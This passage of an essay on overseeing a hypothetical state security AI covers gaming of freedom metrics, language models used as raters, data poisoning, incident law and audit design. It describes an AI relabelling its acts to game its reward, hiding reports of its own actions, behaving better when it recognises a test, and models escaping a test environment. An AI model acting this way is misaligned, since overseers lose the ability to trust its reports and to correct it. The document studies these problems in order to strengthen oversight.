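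If the overseer of the invented security AI counts only freezes, permit delays and watchlist entries, the AI could instead send informal warnings about the movement to banks, insurers and the owners of meeting halls. The overseer can start counting warnings, but the AI may then find another method. It is safer to also count outcomes, such as how many planned marches took place, because that count falls whichever method stopped a march.

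### Relabelled acts and false figures

Suppose the operators of the invented AI start calling any freeze shorter than ten days a "verification hold". If 20 of the 31 freezes qualify, the official number of freezes drops by 65%, to 11, but the account holders are no better off. The 20-day cap might also not apply to the holds. To prevent this, the overseer should define a freeze by its effect, as any period in which an action by the AI stops a customer from paying.

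Operators can also falsify the number without changing its label. The best evidence of how much governments falsify numbers comes from economic statistics. Satellites record how much light a country gives off at night, which tends to rise as its economy grows. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared this light with the growth governments reported. Autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in light, which suggests that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. If a democracy reports 3% growth for a given increase in light, an autocracy would report about 4%.

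Martinez allowed for many differences between countries and found that the gap was wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate or less to stop them. Both points make it less likely that the gap exists only because autocracies' economies give off less light as they grow. The exaggeration also depended on who else could check the figures. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy in an interview that it was concentrated in public investment and government spending, with almost none in foreign trade, which other countries also record.

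A security AI's operators would have the same choice, so the overseer should expect false figures to appear first for watchlist entries, which are harder to check against outside records than account freezes.

### Cosmetic reform

A reform can help people and still give a misleading impression of a country's freedom. Many authoritarian governments have reserved seats in parliament for women without necessarily giving the opposition a better chance of winning. In *Gender Quotas and International Reputation*, Bush and Zetterberg (2020) tested whether such quotas improve a country's image. They described an imaginary autocracy to people in Sweden and the United States, varying whether it had a quota and how many of its members of parliament were women. A higher share of women increased support for giving the country aid in both countries, and made Swedes, but not Americans, see it as more democratic.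 The quota itself increased support for aid only in the United States.

Specialists respond to such reforms too. In a later experiment, 108 people who worked in foreign aid or democracy promotion, about half of them Swedish, compared pairs of imaginary autocracies. A quota made a country 10 percentage points more likely to seem the more democratic of the two, and a law giving women equal economic rights made it 23 points more likely. Making it easier for opposition parties to compete had the largest effect, at 43 points.

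These answers are not necessarily mistakes, since many definitions of democracy include women's rights. But if an overseer relies on one overall score, a government can offset the loss of one freedom with an easier gain in another.

An average can hide the same trade within a single freedom. Suppose the invented AI handles 100 permit applications a year. Ninety are for parades and sports events, which wait three days, and ten are for protests, which wait nine. The average delay is 3.6 days. If the AI cuts the wait for parades and sports events to one day, the average falls by half, to 1.8 days, even though protests still wait nine days.

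### Controlling what raters and respondents know

Governments have sometimes punished the people who collected their statistics. Soviet leaders were displeased with the 1937 census and had the officials in charge of it executed, as the Becker Friedman Institute notes in its summary of Martinez's work.

Pressure can also come from inside the organisation that publishes the scores. *Doing Business* was an annual World Bank ranking of how easy each country made it to run a company. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the bank had hired to investigate irregularities in the data, reported on the edition published in 2017. Before that edition came out, the bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China was unhappy with its ranking. WilmerHale found that the bank's leaders had pressed the staff to improve China's ranking. The staff changed China's data on three topics, which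 moved it from 85th to 78th. They told the investigators that they could not challenge such an order without risking their jobs. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, disputed the findings about her role. The bank ended the ranking in September 2021.

The people who wanted a better result were in charge of the people who calculated it, so they didn't need to bribe anyone or break in. An overseer of a security AI therefore has to protect its analysts from its own managers as well as from the government.

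Operators can distort survey results without putting any pressure on the researchers. Suppose the AI freezes 100 accounts a year and 90 of the holders know why they can't pay. The operators then tell banks to describe each freeze as a technical fault, and only 30 holders learn the real reason. The AI still freezes 100 accounts a year, but the number of people who can tell an interviewer about it has fallen by two thirds. The overseer can detect this by asking people whether they were unable to use their account before asking who was responsible.

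### The information paradox

Raters can learn only about abuses that somebody reports, so a closed society may look better than an open one, and a country may seem to improve as it becomes less free. Human rights researchers call this the information paradox. The figures below are invented.

| | Free press | Press under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Abuses | 40 | 60 |
| Share that the press reports | 50% | 20% |
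| Abuses that raters read about | 20 | 12 |

Abuses have risen by half here, but the number raters read about has fallen by 40%. Experts partly correct for this because they know that a lack of reports means little in a heavily censored country. V-Dem's experts, for instance, still rate China very low. The paradox is more dangerous in a country that is only beginning to close, where raters still trust the press to report abuses.

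It would be worse still if the security AI also moderated news or search results. By pushing down reports of its own freezes, it could affect most of the overseer's outside evidence at once. V-Dem's experts and Freedom House's analysts would read less about the freezes, fewer people would tell interviewers that they had heard of one, and victims who thought they were alone might not complain. All of these sources would then show improvement, but their agreement would not be evidence of it. A state can extend this control to AI models, as China does by requiring companies to restrict politically sensitive content in theirs, which *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes.

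The best protection is a rule that no system may both restrict people and decide what others can read about the restrictions. If a government refuses to adopt this rule, the overseer can check how many of the logged acts ever appeared in the news, and run the same searches from inside and outside the country. If reports of freezes appear near the top of the results abroad but on the tenth page at home, someone at home is probably hiding them.

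### Language models as country raters

An overseer could avoid pressure on human experts by asking a language model to score the country, which would be cheap enough to do every day. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) asked several models to score 171 countries on 53 of V-Dem's indicators. The roughly 9,000 answers from GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost commercial model, cost about 11 cents at the lowest rate.

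#### How accurate they are

*Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) tested two older models on almost the same task. On average, GPT-4o's scores correlated with those of V-Dem's experts at 0.64, and Llama 3.1's at 0.50. But GPT-4o was harsher than the experts in about 80% of countries, and Llama 3.1 was more generous in 97%. Both were furthest off in countries where the experts disagreed with one another. Averaging the two models' scores removed most of the error because one happened to be too harsh and the other too generous, but an overseer could not count on the errors of a new pair to offset each other.

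Denney and DiGiuseppe found correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 with three newer models, none of them among the strongest available. These models may also have seen V-Dem's published scores in training, which would make them look more accurate than they are. More importantly for an overseer, every model did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year. Most scores don't change in a given year, so a model can do well on average by repeating a country's reputation and still miss the decline the overseer is looking for.

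The information paradox may affect models too. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, compared six models' scores for 180 countries with the press freedom index of Reporters Without Borders. All six models scored most countries lower than the index did, and they underrated free countries the most. The gap grew by about 2.5 points for every additional 10 points that the index's experts gave a country.

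Loaiza and colleagues suggest that free countries produce more criticism of themselves, which fills the training data. They did not test this explanation, and a model that avoided very high and very low scores would produce a similar pattern. Five of the six models also favoured their country of origin. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave China nearly 20 points more than the experts did.

#### What goes into the training data

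Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found better evidence that governments can affect a model's judgement through what they publish. In a public set of training data, they found 3.1 million documents containing text that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. The share was 1.64% across all the Chinese documents and as high as 24% among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who blocked official sites would still leave most of this text in the data.

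Waight and colleagues then gave a small open model extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. When the researchers put the same questions to a commercial model in Chinese and English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75% of comparisons. In a wider test covering 37 countries, models were more favourable to a government in its country's own language where the press was less free. This result is only a correlation, and the researchers think the influence so far has been unintentional. But Messing, one of the researchers, says newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media more often than the models in the study did.

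Other groups have published propaganda that seems designed for models to read. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for a pro-Kremlin network of websites in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training. It found 37 of the network's English-language articles there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It is unclear whether any model has learned from them. The model DFRLab tested was too old to have been trained on most of them, and it could not reproduce any text from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

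In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found little sign that such planting works in general. They asked four chatbots about false claims that the same network had spread, and only 5% of 416 answers supported the claims. Links to the network's sites appeared in 8% of answers, nearly always on obscure subjects that reliable sources had not covered, gaps the researchers call data voids.

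This is not much comfort to an overseer, because a small movement against a mining law is the kind of subject that reliable sources don't cover. A few planted articles about violent marchers might be most of what a model could find. Experiments on shopping advice suggest that it doesn't take many. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), planted web pages changed which products 12 models recommended.

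#### Using models to collect evidence

For now, it is safer to use a model to collect evidence than to assign scores, because people can look up a reported event, which makes a false event easier to find than a false score. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose that a model collect evidence with references for each V-Dem question and that human experts check it. *From Text to Events* uses models to turn Freedom House's reports from 1990 to 2024 into lists of political events, which the researchers compared with the work of human coders.

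The overseer can also test whether a model relies on planted material. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) used harmless false stories with distinctive invented details, which made any answer that relied on them recognisable. An overseer could add a few such stories to a private set of documents and check whether the details appear in the model's evidence.

### Who is gaming the measures

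A government may make its record look better to win foreign aid or votes. Even in democracies, overstating economic growth by about 1% was associated with a 0.5% rise in support for the party in power, according to Chan. A security AI could distort its record without any such motive. If its designers reward it for a low burden score, training will favour whatever lowers the score, including giving short freezes a new label, even if nobody ordered it.

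The signs differ, though none is conclusive alone.

| | If the AI is responsible | If the government is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Which figures improve | Those that affect the AI's reward | Also those outside the AI's reach, such as trade or census figures |
| When | After an update to the AI or to its reward | Before an election, aid talks or the publication of an index |
| Where | Wherever the same version of the AI runs | Wherever the same officials are in charge |
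| What the records show | The AI chose the label itself | An official gave an order or edited the entry |

An experiment can help show whether the AI places verification holds because of its reward or because an official wants them. The overseer has the AI's designers count the holds as freezes when they calculate its reward in a randomly chosen half of the regions, and leaves the official statistics alone. If the holds then disappear only in those regions, the AI was responding to its reward. If they continue everywhere, an official probably wanted them. But the government may also have chosen the original reward knowing what it would lead to, so the overseer should find out who approved it.

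AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. An overseer who sends staged donations through the banking system should therefore compare the results with similar real cases. If the AI freezes 5% of the staged accounts and 12% of comparable real ones, it may have noticed which were staged.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

Satellite images of night lights are useful for measuring economic growth because a finance ministry can't edit them. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil combine them with official figures. For countries with poor statistics, the best estimate gives roughly equal weight to each. If a government reports 6% growth and the estimate from the lights is 3%, the combined estimate is about 4.5%.

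Averaging the two figures handles honest mistakes better than deliberate distortion, because a government that adds 2 points to its own figure still adds 1 point to the average. An overseer who suspects gaming should publish both figures and investigate the gap between them.

No instrument can measure freedom directly, so the overseer has to look for records kept by someone other than the AI's operators. Besides the banks' records, it could use those of hall owners, who know who cancelled a booking, and of organisers, who have dated receipts for their permit applications. These records are harder to fake because the operators would have to persuade many people to lie. They could still succeed, especially with banks, which need a licence from the state.

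### Keeping the data in separate hands

Separate custody means no single organisation can change all the evidence. The operators would hold the log, a court would hold the log's latest fingerprint, a university would hold the survey answers, and the banks would hold their own records. In the *Doing Business* case, if an outside body had held a copy of the original data, it would have been much harder to move China up seven places unnoticed.

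Every extra copy of sensitive data is another target for thieves, so each outside body should hold only what it needs for its own check. A government can also use a university's budget to put pressure on it, which is a reason to fund the survey several years in advance.

### When measures disagree

Someone who games one measure usually leaves the others unchanged. So when measures that used to move together start to diverge, it is a warning sign, and the way they diverge suggests where to look.

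| Disagreement | Possible gaming | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows fewer freezes, but banks report as many blocked days | Relabelling | Banks blocked more accounts on their own initiative |
| Permit delays fall, but more marches fail to take place | A switch to unmeasured harms | Organisers lost interest |
| The average delay falls, but protests wait as long as before | Cosmetic reform | A new rule made parades simpler |
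| The log shows more acts, but the press reports fewer | Control of information | A war or an election filled the news |

Measures can differ even when nobody has gamed them, as V-Dem's and Freedom House's did on the size of the decline in American democracy. The overseer should record how far the measures usually differ, ideally before the AI starts work, and investigate only when a gap is unusually wide. It should look especially closely when the gaps all favour the operators, since honest errors should go in both directions.

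### Surprise, rotation and public trust

If the overseer always audits the AI in October, the operators only need to behave well in October. Suppose they break the rules in 40 weeks and follow them in the other 12. If the overseer picks four weeks at random and tells nobody, the chance that all four are among the 12 good weeks is about 0.2%.

The overseer can also choose measures by lottery. It could collect data on 20 measures continuously but draw five every six months to decide the AI's official result. Operators who could game only five measures would, on average, have gamed 1.25 of the five drawn. Rotation would make the official results hard to compare over time, so the overseer should also publish a few fixed measures every year. If the fixed measures improve by 20% and the drawn ones that cover the same harms don't, the operators are probably gaming the fixed ones.

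Both methods depend on secrecy, which can weaken the public's trust in the overseer. Citizens can't check a result if they don't know what went into it. A government facing criticism could cite secret figures as proof that it is right. People who learn that another state body has been quietly gathering data about protests may also become more afraid to join one.

Most of the secrecy can be temporary. The overseer can publish all 20 measures and the lottery rules in advance, and post a cryptographic commitment to each draw, like the one judges could use for secret orders. After six months, it would reveal which measures it drew and publish all the results. Anyone could then verify that it had not changed the draw to suit the results.

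The names of survey respondents and of raters who might face punishment should stay secret for longer. V-Dem protects its experts this way, but outsiders then have to trust its choice of experts. An overseer could let a court examine the list of raters and report whether any of them work for the government, without publishing names.

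## Combining the evidence and deciding what to do

When measures diverge, the overseer knows where to investigate but still has to decide whether to act. Suppose the overseer of the hypothetical security AI receives four results within a few months, none of which alone would justify restraining the AI.

| Result (invented) | What it adds | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly restrictions rose from about 100 to 105, and the CUSUM chart raised an alarm | The rise is probably not chance | A real wave of terrorist financing |
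| Self-censorship rose from 30% to 33% | More people are giving up lawful protests, donations or posts | Polarisation, or fear after an attack |
| People in the mining region hold 4% of bank accounts but submitted 7% of complaints | One region may be bearing more of the burden | A campaign that encouraged complaints |
| V-Dem and Freedom House scores did not change | There is no sign of a national decline | The scores are too coarse or too late to register harm to one movement |

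The complaints are the weakest sign of trouble, but the overseer should still count them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people's reports, rather than automated monitors, brought 38.3% of incidents to light.

### Adding up the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The overseer starts with a prior, the probability that the AI is causing cumulative suppression before any of these results came in. Each result then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if there is suppression than if there isn't:

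new odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3.

Suppose the prior is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and the ratios are 3 for the log, 2 for the survey and 1.5 for the complaints. The new odds are 1/19 × 3 × 2 × 1.5, or about 0.47, which is a probability of 0.47 / 1.47, or 32%.

The ratios can be multiplied only if nothing but suppression links the results, and other events may link them too. After a terrorist attack, for example, the AI would freeze more accounts and people would be more nervous about joining a crowd, so the log and survey figures would both rise even without suppression. If the survey adds no information beyond the log, its ratio is 1 instead of 2. The new odds are then 1/19 × 4.5, or about 0.24, and the probability of suppression is only 19%.

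The survey's questions about causes can help the overseer choose between these figures. The survey adds little to the log's evidence if the rise is mostly among people who feared violence, and more if it is mostly among people who thought a public authority might act against them.

The prior matters even more.

| Prior | Probability if the results are independent | Probability if the survey repeats the log |
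|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 4% |
| 5% | 32% | 19% |
| 20% | 69% | 53% |

Nobody has a track record from which to calculate the prior. The overseer could estimate the log's ratio by adding restrictions on an imaginary movement to copies of old logs and checking how often the alarm sounds. The other two ratios would be mostly judgement, so the overseer should publish the whole table. The calculation is still useful because the overseer has to state each assumption, and anyone who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

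### Why an unchanged index is weak evidence of safety

The AI's operators will probably point out that the country's liberty scores have not changed. Taking V-Dem's results for 2025 as a rough guide, this should count for little. At least 40 of the 44 countries in sustained decline (91%) had no statistically significant change in that one year, and neither did nearly all the other countries.

An unchanged score is almost as likely in a declining country as anywhere else, so its likelihood ratio is about 0.91. That would lower the overseer's estimate from 32% to 30%. Even this reduction is probably too large, because the 44 declines were national, and the ratio for harm to one small movement would be closer to 1.

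Several unchanged years would be stronger evidence, but the overseer can't multiply 0.91 by itself for each year, because an expert who misses a decline one year is likely to miss it the next.

### Incident rules that assess one event at a time

Laws on AI incidents could require operators to report a harmful pattern, but current laws mostly address single events. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, April 2026) examined the EU AI Act and SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, and found that both assess incidents individually. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. The EU act recognises that harm can spread at scale, but doesn't require anyone to look for patterns.

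The researchers also wrote eight criteria of their own for deciding which incidents need an international response, including one that groups incidents with a shared root cause. They applied the criteria to ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. In one case, users of the AI model Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. On a five-level severity scale, a single image might rate 2 or 3, but the researchers rated the millions of images together at 4 or 5.

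Even when grouped, the images reached only level 3 in each category of harm under a strict reading of the scale's numerical definitions, and the scale had no way to combine categories. The decision to escalate the case therefore depended partly on judgement. A movement that had lost a moderate amount of each of three freedoms could be underrated in the same way.

Ten cases are a small sample, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. But the finding about the two laws doesn't depend on the sample, because it comes from the laws' wording. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, also warns that incident records probably undercount slow harms, because these rarely produce an event to report.

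The operators of the invented AI might have nothing to report. The EU act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and a permitted act, judged on its own, breaches none. Unless someone assesses the 105 permitted acts together, they count as zero incidents. Even sudden events may fall outside the reporting rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) argues that future incidents may not be reportable.

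The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) requires banks and other financial firms to treat recurring computer incidents as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for this every month, though the smallest are exempt. According to the regulation, repeated minor incidents can be a sign of serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

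Suppose a fault in a critical payment service affects 6% of a bank's customers in February, the same fault affects a different 5% in May, and both incidents make the news. An incident in a critical service is generally major if it passes two thresholds from a list that includes media coverage and affecting more than 10% of customers. Together the two incidents affected 11%, so the bank must report them as one major incident.

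A similar rule for a security AI would need three changes. It should group acts by the people they affect as well as by cause, since the freezes, permit delays and watchlist entries had different legal grounds. It should also cover a longer period, because the hypothetical AI took eight months to wear the movement down. And someone other than the operator should do the monthly check.

### Setting thresholds from the costs of error

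The overseer doesn't need to be certain before acting. Let *F* be the cost of responding to a false alarm and *M* the cost of failing to respond to a real decline. If *p* is the probability of suppression, a response is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a decline is three times as bad as responding to a false alarm, the threshold for responding is a 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, probability of a decline. Each response has its own threshold, because pausing a power can let an attack through, while reading more files takes only staff time.

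| Response | Cost of a false alarm : cost of a missed decline (invented) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| A cap on one category of act | 1 : 3 | 25% |
| A reversible pause | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| A new liberty constraint | 4 : 1 | 80% |

With these thresholds, the overseer's decision depends on whether the survey repeats information already in the log. At 30%, the overseer would order a closer review and a cap, but at 19%, only the review.

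The costs are value judgements. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their own thresholds are too, and warn that such systems favour harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, over diffuse ones. Parliament should therefore set the cost ratios publicly before the AI starts work. If the overseer chose them after an alarm, it could pick ratios that justified the decision it already preferred.

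### From closer review to a new constraint

In the invented case, the overseer starts with a 30% probability of suppression. Its reviewers sort the files by the people affected and find that 105 of the acts affected one movement. If that finding is six times as likely with suppression as without it, the probability rises to 72%.

During the review, the overseer caps permit delays rather than account freezes, because delaying fewer marches is less dangerous than freezing fewer accounts. No group may have more than two protests delayed in six months.

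France has long had a cap of this kind. The prime minister limits how many intelligence wiretaps can be in force at once, after consulting the Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR), which reviews the intelligence services' surveillance requests. From 2019 to 2023, wiretap requests rose by 3.6%, while surveillance requests overall rose by 29.1%. The CNCTR thinks the cap and the services' limited capacity to process recordings probably both helped to keep wiretaps stable.

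Surveillance grew faster outside the cap. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), parliament's intelligence committee, counted 5,715 opinions on requests to collect data from computers and phones in 2024, up from 2,418 in 2020, a pandemic year. From 2019 to 2024, the increase was 59%, compared with 14% for wiretaps. The CNCTR attributes the growth in intrusive methods to encrypted messaging, which makes wiretaps less productive, so the cap may not have caused the shift. An overseer that caps one category should still watch the others closely.

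At 72%, the overseer can also justify pausing some of the AI's actions. It could stop the AI from adding people to the watchlist merely because they sent money to a frozen account, and pause some freezes in randomly chosen regions to test whether they are what stopped the marches. Suppose marches are three times as likely to resume in those regions if the AI had been suppressing them. If they do resume, the probability of suppression rises to 89%. If they don't, it should fall only slightly, because a movement that has given up may need longer to recover.

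The overseer now has grounds to add a liberty constraint that bars the AI from delaying a permit because of a problem its own freeze caused. That would have prevented the delay after the movement couldn't pay its stewards. As Yudkowsky's argument suggests, the AI may find another route to the same result, so the overseer has to keep counting the marches that take place.

Restoring what people lost doesn't have to wait for any of these thresholds. If a review finds that someone is on the watchlist without good reason, the entry should be removed, whether or not it was part of a pattern. The AI can release money, and the authorities can give the movement an early date for its next march, but neither can give back the weeks it lost before the parliamentary vote. The permanence of some losses is a strong reason to start with responses that take little effort, even when the probability of suppression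 is low.

### Who should have the power to act

| | Independence | Access to evidence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | High | Often limited by secrecy | Usually slow, but the law can set deadlines |
| Parliament | Depends on the governing majority | Often limited by secrecy | Slow |
| Independent auditor | High if its members and budget are secure | High if the law grants it | Hours or days |
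| Operator | Low | Complete | Immediate |

Courts are independent, but they can be slow. New York's stop-and-frisk ruling came in 2013 and covered stops going back to 2004. Secrecy can also block a case, as it did in Wikimedia's lawsuit against the NSA. In France, people who think they are under illegal surveillance can go to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, but they can't see the file. The CNCTR has suggested letting them choose a lawyer from a small security-cleared group, as in Britain.

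Parliament has the best claim to decide how much liberty to trade for security, but it may not protect liberty. In December 2014 the French parliament's intelligence committee recommended raising the wiretap quota, and ministers agreed, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 74465*.

The CNCTR shows how fast an independent auditor can work. In 2025 it had nine members (four judges, four members of parliament and one outside expert) and 22 staff. It gives an opinion on every domestic request, normally within 24 hours, or 72 if several members must consider it. Urgent requests generally take less than an hour. But the law doesn't give the commission direct access to the systems where the services keep data from people's computers. By 2027, the services aim to put all this data in one place that the commission can search. Complaints from people who feared illegal surveillance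 nearly doubled in 2023, and the commission could not fully check them because it isn't allowed to look in certain security files.

The commission also can't forbid surveillance, because the prime minister makes the decision. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État found this kind of prior review insufficient, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale. Parliament changed the law that July. Now, if the prime minister overrides the commission, the court must rule within 24 hours, and the surveillance normally can't start until it has.

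The operator sees everything first and can stop the AI at once, but has the least reason to admit a problem. Gomez and colleagues make the same point about AI developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assign separate responsibilities for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This separation may help a company notice its own mistakes, but everyone involved still works under the same management.

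No single body is independent, well informed and fast enough, so it makes sense to divide the power. The auditor could order a review, a cap or a pause of up to 30 days, and the operator would have to obey immediately. A court would review the complete log and confirm or cancel any pause within 24 hours. Parliament would decide on permanent constraints.

### Whether attackers could exhaust a cap

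A cap on account freezes could help attackers. Suppose the hypothetical AI may freeze no more than 200 accounts at a time. A terrorist group could send suspicious payments through 200 innocent people's accounts on Monday, wait for the AI to freeze them, and make its real transfers on Tuesday, when the AI has reached its cap.

Limits for each person or group are harder to exploit, since freezing one person's account uses up nobody else's allowance. If the overseer sets a national cap, the AI should be able to lift its least justified freeze to make room for an urgent one. The French quota allows this kind of swap because it limits how many wiretaps are in force at once, not the total for the year. It is also divided among ministries, so the interior ministry can't use up the defence ministry's share. In an emergency, the AI could ask a judge to approve extra freezes within an hour.

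But a cap can become meaningless if exceptions are easy to get. The French wiretap quota rose from 1,180 in 1991 to 3,800 in 2019, as the table below shows.

| Year | 1991 | 1997 | 2003 | 2014 | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum wiretaps at once | 1,180 | 1,540 | 1,670 | 2,190 | 2,700 | 3,040 | 3,600 | 3,800 |

The government raised the quota in 2017, 2018 and 2019, each time when the services had nearly reached it. In 2019 the CNCTR agreed that the continuing terrorist threat justified the increase. The commission may have been right, but a quota that rises whenever it is nearly full does little to limit surveillance. The commission has sometimes objected. Also in 2019, it found a proposed quota for another kind of surveillance too high and suggested 1,000, which the prime minister accepted.

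The French figures show that governments can raise a cap quickly when they think security requires it, so any increase in the AI's cap should expire after a few months unless parliament renews it. The figures can't show whether the quota ever caused the services to miss an attack.

### Preventing alarms from becoming routine

People soon stop responding to an alarm that sounds all the time. If the overseer runs a separate CUSUM chart for each of 300 groups, and each chart gives one false alarm every 740 weeks on average, the overseer will get about 21 false alarms a year. Sidhu and colleagues note that large numbers of alerts already burden the people who check AI systems.

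Gomez and colleagues found a similar problem with harms that never stop, such as psychological harm from chatbots. If a continuing harm always triggers escalation, escalation becomes meaningless, but if it never does, nobody responds. They recommend an approach from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. An abnormal change in how common, severe or concentrated the harm is would then trigger escalation.

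For a security AI, this would reduce the number of alarms, but steady suppression could come to seem normal. The overseer therefore also needs a limit on the level of harm, measured from a fixed baseline. When harm passes that limit, the overseer could have 30 days either to order a response or to publish its reasons for accepting the higher level. If it did neither, the case would go to the court automatically. Any acceptance would expire after six months.

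Reviewers can also get used to approving things. The CNCTR handled 835,744 requests in ten years. Its ten-year review, *La CNCTR : dix ans de contrôle*, reports that unfavourable opinions fell from 2% of the total in 2016 to 0.4% in 2025, after a temporary rise to 1.1% in 2022. The commission has attributed an earlier fall to better training in the services and more discussion before they submit a request, but the figures would look the same if reviewers had become less critical.

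An overseer can test which explanation is right by adding a few invented, obviously flawed requests to the reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers reject 19 out of 20, a low refusal rate on real requests probably means those requests are good. If they approve half, the review has become routine. The test requests must never reach the AI, and the overseer should leave them out of every published total.
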